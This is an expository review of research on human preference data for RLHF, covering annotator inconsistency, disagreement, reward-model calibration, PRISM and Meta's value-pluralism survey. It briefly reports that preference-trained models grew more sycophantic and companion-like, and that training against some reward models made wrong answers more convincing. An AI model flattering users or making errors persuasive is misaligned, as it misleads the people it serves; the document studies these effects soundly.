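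Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran randomised experiments on how training participants and changing the wording of the question affected their answers. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, where each move subtracted a point, each coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. People might judge a clip by the points earned so far, which favours one that collects a coin while heading away from the goal. Or they might judge it by how good the decisions were, which favours one that heads straight for the goal but has not yet reached it. A learning algorithm has to assume that people use one of these methods, and it learns the wrong thing if they use the other.

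Showing participants the relevant totals, or teaching them to work the totals out, moved their choices towards the intended way of judging. Changing only the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some combinations of question and game. People who learned to judge decisions gave data from which the algorithm more often learned to play well. Those who learned to add up points matched the algorithm's assumption better, but the algorithm played comparatively poorly after learning from their data. When participants moved to a new game, the training in adding up points carried over, but the training in judging decisions did not, possibly because the participants were tired.

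The training groups had only ten people each, and the experimenters had told everyone what each move was worth. Annotators of chat responses have no such scoring table. For language models, the experiment therefore supports only the modest conclusion that the wording of the question matters. Annotators asked to choose the response "you would rather receive" may answer differently from those asked to choose the response "that would help most users", and a developer should decide which kind of judgment the reward model is meant to learn.

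How often annotators choose a "no preference" option depends heavily on the instructions. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators compared human and AI tutors on 30 pairs of dialogues and could call a pair equal only when absolutely necessary. The first five annotators listed in the results did so for at most two of the 30 pairs on any criterion. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where "equal" was an ordinary answer, it was the combined verdict on 30.9% of pairs. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and neither project randomly varied the option. A tie also doesn't show whether both responses were good or both bad, a limitation that Kreutzer and colleagues noted in their translation task.

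Developers also have to decide what to do with ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training because the standard loss needs a winner. This removes forced guesses from the data, but it also loses the information that people found two responses equally good. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences because slight ones were so inconsistent. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they under-represent close calls, which will still come up when people use the product.

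More time may not fix the hurried judgements in Wen and colleagues' experiment. One of their reward models learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing. Extra pay may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested, and a bonus did not make them more accurate. Correct and incorrect answers both took 55 seconds on average, but nobody was assigned to work slowly or quickly, so reflection could still help. Checking a suggested label is also a different task from stating a preference.

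Annotators can also get help from a model, but that help may be least reliable where they need it most. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people used an AI fact-checking assistant to judge whether sentences were factual. The AI had been less confident about these sentences, and it was significantly less accurate on them than people working alone. Its searches and quotations might still be useful, but its verdicts could mislead. The same risk applies when a developer sends people the items that a model labels with low confidence and then offers them that model's advice.

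*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce careless errors. The advice is sensible, but Kraus and Kroll did not test it in a trial. They also warn against defining a subjective idea too precisely, and cite a research team at the University of California, Los Angeles, that classified television programmes by how violent they were. The team focused on getting its annotators to agree and succeeded, but the annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

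## Datasets with several ratings: why annotators disagree

Annotators can agree because they react to a text the same way, or because narrow instructions leave them little choice, as happened with the television programmes. Most preference datasets can't show which, since they keep one label per pair or publish only an average. A few keep several people's judgements of the same item, which shows how much annotators disagree with each other. Even fewer include items that the same person judged twice, so that readers can see how often a person's own judgement changes.

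A simple model separates the two. Suppose annotator $a$ gives response $i$ the score

$$s_{ai} = q_i + t_{ai} + e$$

where $q_i$ is the quality that everyone sees, $t_{ai}$ is the annotator's stable personal view, and $e$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. If the three vary independently, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the correlations between two people's scores and between one person's scores on two occasions are

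$$\rho_{\text{two people}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \rho_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, agreement was 0.23 between different students and 0.40 when the same student rated an item twice. If we treat these figures as correlations, shared quality accounts for about 23% of the variation, stable personal views for 17% and inconsistency for 60%. Without repeated items, the experiment could not have separated personal views from inconsistency, which together account for 77%.

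The proportions depend on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. When they later saw a pair again in reversed order, no annotator's rating changed by more than one point out of five. Yet agreement between annotators (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. These ratings were not preferences, but they show that annotators can be consistent individually and still disagree with each other.

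### Ten reasons for choosing different responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could choose a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from one to five. For HelpSteer2, the researchers counted a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant.

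By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the items with the most disagreement.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. Many pairs had more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

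| Class | Causes, with shares of diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request (20%, 22%) | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response introduces itself in character and the other displays a command prompt |
| Style | Length (38%, 44%), format (20%, 32%), aesthetic taste (14%, 22%), complexity (10%, 10%) | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 |
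| Refusals | Safety (16%, 0%), the model's abilities (4%, 4%), answering or refusing (5%, 4%), two kinds of refusal (20%, 0%) | Asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response says there are none and the other lists some |
| Errors | False statements or broken output (14%, 24%) | Asked how to find a generator of a group of integers, a response suggests a method for finding prime numbers |

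Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. In support of this, 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs drew significant preferences in both directions, and a momentary slip seems less likely to produce a strong preference for the worse response. The amount of disagreement alone would not establish the conclusion, because random mistakes can also cause frequent disagreement. If four annotators each picked the better response 90% of the time and slipped at random otherwise, they would fail to agree on about 34% of pairs ($1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4$).

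The causes are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the texts without asking the annotators whether length had decided their choice. The labelling also covered only diverging pairs, so it can't show whether large differences in length are more common among diverging pairs than among those on which everyone agreed. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

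### How reward models score divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models and measuring the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. For the model trained on MultiPref's majority choices, this probability averaged 0.79 on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice and 0.80 on diverging pairs, so the model was about as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed.

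Majority labels partly explain this, because a three-to-one vote and a four-to-none vote produce the same label. They also made the reward model overconfident, given that it matched individual annotators' choices only 66% of the time. Training on every annotator's label lowered its confidence on agreed pairs to 0.67, closer to its accuracy, but the model still could not distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

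The researchers measured that ability by AUROC, here the chance that the gap in scores is smaller for a randomly chosen divided pair than for an undivided one. Guessing gives 0.5, and every reward model that produced a single score, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The average gaps were somewhat more encouraging for a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly, at 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging ones.

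Training can then amplify the misplaced confidence, as it amplified the 73% majority in the deposit example. At $\beta = 0.5$, an 80% chance of winning becomes a 94-to-6 split, even though the annotators may have been divided two against two.

AI judges also pick a winner about as often when annotators disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of those where they diverged. When people disagreed over whether a model should have answered or refused, the judge favoured the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model that predicts a spread of scores to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to answer or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the answer every time.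 In six other cases, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them.

A model that refuses whenever some users would want it to, or that asks for clarification instead of guessing, therefore loses points for a defensible policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. This makes the scores fairer, but the developer still has to decide how the model should handle those prompts and needs another test of whether it does so.

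### When more than one answer is good

Some disagreement arises because an annotator has to choose between two good answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these guesses at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer but at 0.57 when it had several. The test is small and uses guesses about people's preferences instead of counting them, but it suggests that reward models predict public opinion less accurately on open questions than on factual ones.

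Annotators could judge whether each response is acceptable instead of choosing a winner. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. A question about the country's year of independence, for example, can reasonably be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty participants judged AI responses to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, with three responses and three judges per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority of the judges found at least two responses acceptable. A system that kept only the winner would have discarded the other acceptable responses.

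Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cultural, regional and historical viewpoints coexist. The figure is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged (65%), and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses.

The researchers also report that picking a single winner made the response in position A look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, although majorities accepted all three about equally often. Ties are common with only three votes per response, and random votes would give about 56, 31 and 19 wins if ties went to A first and then to B. A's lead may therefore come mostly from the tie-breaking rule. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different viewpoints than these counts. Asking whether each response is acceptable is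 still useful, because a preference label can't show whether the losing response was unacceptable or merely second best.

### Experts with different standards

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' experiment disagreed even though they shared a rubric and had practised using it in a 90-minute session. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead a person to seek help or make them close the chat. Expert C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances, and applied the strictest standards.

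The experts disagreed most over "boundaries", or how clearly a response acknowledges the limits of AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a two out of five, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a two to 96% of the responses that Expert A gave a four, a consistent pattern that carelessness is unlikely to explain.

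However, each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the experiment can't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in strictness, which would disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of scoring them. Someone who gives nearly every response a two has almost no preferences to record. The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries would come up again only when just one response in a pair contained the reminder.

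Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin rating, so that each rating stays linked to the standard the expert used. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for a system to act cautiously or involve a person. In their data, this would apply to responses about suicide and hallucinations, where ratings deviated from the average by about 0.6 points.

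With larger groups of annotators, researchers can test whether disagreement follows people's backgrounds. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them chosen to be borderline, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a panel that matches the population on age, education and politics may miss much of the disagreement in that population.

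### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on opinion survey research to discuss inconsistency in one person's answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question on different occasions, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers, called non-attitudes, fail to predict what people do or what they think about related issues. Offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

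The idea that people construct their preferences when asked has more evidence to support it. In experiments from the 1970s, people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. People also respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. One explanation, from the political scientist John Zaller, is that people hold many relevant considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

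If annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from one another, but each does so consistently, repeating a question will not reveal the difference. To detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same question works differently in different groups. The psychiatrists may have understood the criteria differently, since the correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for Expert B but 0.40 for Expert A.

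The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators have different values, a developer might personalise the model. If they understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. If they had no opinion, the developer can't learn anything from their answers.

### Contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

To see how often people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored AI responses in their own conversations. The researchers counted a difference of 15 points or more, on a scale of about 100, as inconsistent.

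| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with inconsistent scores | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PluriHarms rates nearly match because everyone rated the same seven pairs of prompts. In PRISM, the median is almost three times the overall rate, apparently because it was calculated from a different pool of pairs. An appendix describes 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to their opening prompt side by side. If the larger pool includes different answers to the same prompt, many of those scores should differ. The 56.4% median is therefore weak evidence that a typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

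Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the person may have preferred one response to the other.

PluriHarms contains seven pairs of similar prompts but no repeated prompts. In four of the pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. A person who gave that prompt a much higher score agreed with the researchers, yet such cases make up about 106 of the 240 counted as inconsistent. In the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, which give a fairer estimate of inconsistency, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

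In the most extreme case, one annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The wording also affected the group's average scores, which were 80 and 65. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have considered maximising power ordinary engineering.

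Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the causes in 44 PRISM cases where the prompt, response and model were all identical.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
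| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A response agreeing with the user about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among judgements in general. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic remarks were classed as non-attitudes, which is unsurprising because the researchers used the type of content to help decide the cause. Some of the changes in score may not reflect non-attitudes at all. If a participant scored the greeting beside other models' replies, it could have looked good next to a poor reply and dull next to a better one.

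### What removing inconsistent annotators changes

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. For this analysis they used a different measure of inconsistency, which compares how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and within random groups of prompts.

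This measure uses different prompts about the same theme rather than repeated questions. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful annotator should score mild and serious requests differently. Someone who considers all requests about self-harm equally dangerous would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a request for prevention advice from a request for methods. The measure therefore partly reflects how people think about harm.

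The published figure for reversals also appears to combine two analyses. In simulations with panels of five annotators, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The total is 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure. Reversals are easy to produce in this dataset because so many prompts are borderline, so a useful control would be to count the reversals after leaving out a random half of the annotators.

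According to the abstract, filtering also shifts the average rating by over 13 points. In the analysis, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent annotators, with the more consistent ones rating prompts as more harmful. If the two halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points. That shift is still substantial, but it could mean either that unreliable people are more permissive or that people who distinguish more finely between prompts are more permissive.

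### Carelessness, noise and averages

Carelessness could explain some of the contradictions. The score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt certainly looks careless. Ghafouri and colleagues say the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, but they give no data for this. Still, screening may not be enough. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements for failed attention checks and other problems, yet when ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days, their slight preferences were still too inconsistent to use. A developer would discard the scores for greetings whether the annotator was careless or had no opinion. But more careful reading would not settle whether a neutral answer to the question about Kanye West is balanced or evasive.

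A more technical reply is that better statistical models can absorb the noise, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues object that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artefacts need different treatment, so they should not all go into one error term. But in their appendix they propose separating variation due to inconsistency from variation due to stable preferences, which is much the same idea. Both approaches need repeated judgements to tell $t$ from $e$.

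For some purposes, rating errors average out at scale. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where advertisements should appear in AI responses, and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 in two versions of the task, so chance had little effect on the average. But both halves could share the same biases, and their agreement doesn't show how many people dislike the placement preferred overall.

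The psychiatrists' ratings illustrate how far averaging can go. If single ratings have reliability $\rho$, the average of $n$ people's ratings has reliability

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For all the rubric's factors together, $\rho$ was 0.27, and averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.53. Averaging ratings from about 25 similar psychiatrists would raise it to 0.90. A developer could then predict the average rating of another such panel quite accurately, but that average would blend the psychiatrists' clinical approaches into one that perhaps none of them would use with a patient.

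### Asking some questions twice

The cheapest improvement is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, so that each annotator repeats 15 to 20. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating 15 to 20 items is enough to catch people who answer at random, but not to rank the careful ones. If an annotator's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 80%, the rate measured from 20 repeats will typically be off by about nine percentage points.

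More expensive checks include asking the same question in two wordings, repeating at least a fifth of the items after a week or two, and interviewing annotators about their reasons. Adding an "unsure" option costs almost nothing, provided annotators don't lose pay for using it. No one has yet shown that these checks lead to better models, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model. A fair test of filtering would compare it with removing the same number of annotators at random.

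## International surveys: who is asked and what they are shown

Asking annotators the same question twice tests whether their answers are stable, but not whether people elsewhere would answer differently or whether anyone would have preferred a response they weren't shown. Two large projects address these gaps. PRISM recruited a much wider range of people than earlier datasets and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Community Alignment also changed which responses people saw.

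### PRISM: linking ratings to people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. PRISM attaches a pseudonymous ID to every judgement, as advised in the review of 95 papers on feedback that Hannah Rose Kirk also led. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, who earned £9 an hour in late 2023 and took about 70 minutes.

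Participants first completed a survey. They described in their own words how an AI model should behave and what they valued in life, gave their demographic details, and used 100-point sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. Most rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness near the top of the scale. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values (mean 54, standard deviation 26).

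Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something tied to their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Participants wrote their own prompts, and up to four models answered the opening one. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without being told what a good response was. The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and offered two responses at each later turn.

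Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, so that countries with many crowdworkers would not dominate the sample. About 900 participants came from the rest of the world.

### Topics, rankings and welfare

The first analysis examined who raises which topics. Software grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, and the researchers tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics a person raised. After adjusting for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people raised elections and travel more than younger people, and people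 in every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

These differences matter for training because a group that rarely raises a topic has little influence over how a model handles it. But the differences were modest, and 84% of the clusters of closely similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. One cluster, about whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Differences in ratings remained even when people had asked nearly the same thing, so they did not come only from people discussing different subjects.

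The second analysis ranked the 21 models by how often their responses beat others, and the order varied with topic and location. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and Mistral-7b rose seven places among Africans. I would not rely on any single regional shift.

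 Random samples of 100 people were enough to scramble the order of the top ten models, and the regional groups were not large.

The third analysis tested how the choice of annotators affects everyone else. The researchers drew a group of people, chose the model with the group's highest average rating, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. They repeated this with representative groups of 10 to 100 people and with groups of 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. In the US sample, all-male groups tended to pick worse models for the population than representative groups did. Groups of 100 white people picked models that did slightly better for the population on average but left non-white people worse off.

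Even the best choice left many people wanting something else. When the most popular model for the US sample appeared alongside others, participants chose it only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The conclusion is reasonable, but the figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because chance with four options is 25%. Suppose everyone shares the same wavering preferences, and the best model leads three equal rivals by 0.9 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Extended to four options, the formula gives it

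$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+3} \approx 45\%$$

of choices, yet it would beat each rival 71% of the time head to head. A score of 45% is therefore compatible with a divided population or with one that broadly agrees. The analysis also picks among finished models, so it shows how a sample can affect others without measuring what happens when a developer trains on that sample's feedback.

### What people say they want and what they reward

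PRISM asked participants three questions about the same qualities. Before the conversations, they said how important each quality was to them in general. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening response had performed on each quality and how much that quality had mattered to their choice. The two ratings given after a conversation were closely related for every quality except safety, but both were only weakly related to the importance participants had given the qualities in general.

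People may not know what drives their choices, or researchers may have measured the qualities badly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested both explanations using 29,347 opening responses from PRISM. They compared responses to the same prompt, which removes differences between people and requests, and adjusted for the model and the position on screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings, even though the models had been told to stay within 50 words to keep length from influencing preferences. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, while ratings fell about 2 points per standard deviation of refusals and disclaimers. The survey had not asked about length, refusals or disclaimers.

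The team then checked whether people who prioritised a quality rewarded it more in their ratings. With simple textual measures, such as counting cautionary phrases to represent safety, the average effect was 0.09 rating points, which was not clearly different from zero. But the textual measures were poor. Counts of cautionary phrases, for instance, had almost no relation to how safe participants thought a response was. When the team instead used other participants' impressions of each model, the average effect rose to 0.93 points. People who cared relatively more about factuality favoured models that others found factual. Deliberately mismatching the priorities and the impressions removed the effect, so it was not just due to some models being better overall.

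The stated priorities therefore contain only a little information. Concrete requests predicted the effect of length better than stated priorities did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Asking users "Do you prefer short answers?" on a settings page may therefore help more than asking how much they value helpfulness, although nobody has yet compared the two directly.

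Neither kind of statement helped much in predicting individual choices. A model of the average participant correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out response pairs. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant raised it by 1.11. Adding demographics and experience with AI made predictions worse.

Chen and colleagues estimate that people still differ considerably in how much weight they give to length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses, other things being equal. But the median person had only six conversations, which is too few to identify who those people are. In simulations where people differed by the estimated amount, weights calculated from two halves of a person's history had a correlation of only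 0.04. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some of the ratings are inconsistent.

### Returning to the same people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, run in September 2025 with 530 of the PRISM participants. Daily use of language models in this group had risen from 5% to 32%. When participants saw the statement they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

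That is encouraging, but it is a lenient test of stability. Participants were shown the statement as their own, and Wu's experiment with swapped responses suggests that people readily defend a choice they believe they made. Nearly half of the returning participants also edited their statements, though usually only slightly. Asking them to write a new statement before seeing the old one would have been a harder test.

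Participants also compared four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, and another received a description of the user in its prompt. The other two were trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one of these also learned something about each individual. Participants chose the first response from the model that learned about individuals 31.8% of the time, the one trained only on the pooled ratings 28.5%, the unmodified model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%, so most of the gain from training came from the pooled feedback.

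The preferred models also became wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to present themselves as companions. Each extra 100 characters in a first response raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjusting for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, while the individually trained model kept a significant one. A broader sample of people can still prefer model behavior that serves them badly over time.

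### The response nobody offers

Recruiting more varied people helps only if they see responses that reflect their differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led by Lily Zhang and Smitha Milli at Meta, gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, annotators can choose the warmest or the shortest, but their choices won't show that some of them wanted a religious reply.

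More annotators would not solve this. If they are never shown a religious reply, the preference data would look the same whether all of them were devout or none were. A reply that is never shown contributes nothing to the reward model's loss, so its score is a guess based on other text.

Researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. People judged responses in their local language, and those in India could choose Hindi or English. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to their mother, and chose one of four responses to each.

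The responses varied along dimensions of human values. The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and diversity. For each prompt, the researchers generated responses with Llama and selected one for each end of a dimension and one balanced response, then added Llama's ordinary response as the fourth option.

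Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response counted as 1, the balanced response as 0.5, and the response at the opposite end as 0. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on both dimensions. A GPT-4o judge placed the responses of 21 language models on the same scales. People in every country were widely scattered around the middle, while the models' English responses almost all fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner.

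### What the 41% figure measures

The project's best-known result is that the models match only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers.

Many participants preferred the ordinary Llama response, choosing it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis leaves those choices out because this response usually fell at the same end of the scale as one of the selected responses, and would have given that end two of the four options. The 41% therefore covers only the cases where people chose a different response. Including choices of the ordinary response moved people's scores towards self-expression, although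 many in every country still leaned towards survival values.

The scores are also based on few choices. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two main dimensions, so if the two were equally common, each person answered about seven prompts per dimension. Excluding choices of the ordinary response would leave an average of fewer than three choices per dimension in the United States. With so few, the scores of people choosing at random among three options would also vary widely. If each score came from three random choices and the lowest model scores were exactly at the midpoint, about 40% of these people would count as matched.

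The ordinary response won much more than a quarter of the choices in every country, so the choices were not wholly random. But the scatter alone can't separate settled differences in values from weak preferences. A better test would check whether people who choose traditional responses to half of their prompts also do so for the other half.

The models' position is harder to explain as chance, because random variation would not put all 21 in the same corner. However, the judge may have exaggerated it. It had to choose which of two responses was more secular-rational, with almost no room for a tie, so it may have counted practical advice with no religious content as secular. On the selected responses, whose positions the researchers had labelled, it was right 80% to 84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% for the survival dimension. Ordinary model responses may be harder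 to classify.

The two dimensions also describe what people want only coarsely. The judge's definition of survival values combines concern for security with low trust and tolerance, but someone who picks a cautious travel plan may still be trusting and tolerant. An earlier exploratory exercise let about 200 people per country write their own preferred responses. Its results supported the choice of dimensions, but the samples were small and unrepresentative. In the main survey, preferences on the two dimensions varied mainly within countries rather than between them, which suggests that nationality is a poor proxy for a person's preferences.

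### Asking for four different answers

Developers usually produce the options by running a model several times, which changes the wording more than the values. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses produced this way contained one expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values.

Generating more responses would be an inefficient remedy. If each has the same independent chance $p$ of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. A result of 15% implies that $p$ is about 4%, so a developer would need about 23 responses to reach 60%, more than people would want to compare.

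The Meta team instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The model writes them in sequence, so it can make each one unlike those before it. The team calls this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the request mentioned neither. The models could already write such responses but seldom did by default.

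The team then tested whether the new options made preferences easier to learn. Using PRISM's opening prompts, they compared three sets of responses: ordinary ones from Llama, the original ones from PRISM's 21 models, and deliberately different ones from Llama. The GPT-4o judge picked the response that best expressed a target value, and the team trained models on those choices. The table shows how often the judge rated a small Llama model as expressing the target value better after supervised fine-tuning and DPO than before.

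| Target value | Ordinary Llama responses | PRISM's original responses | Deliberately different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

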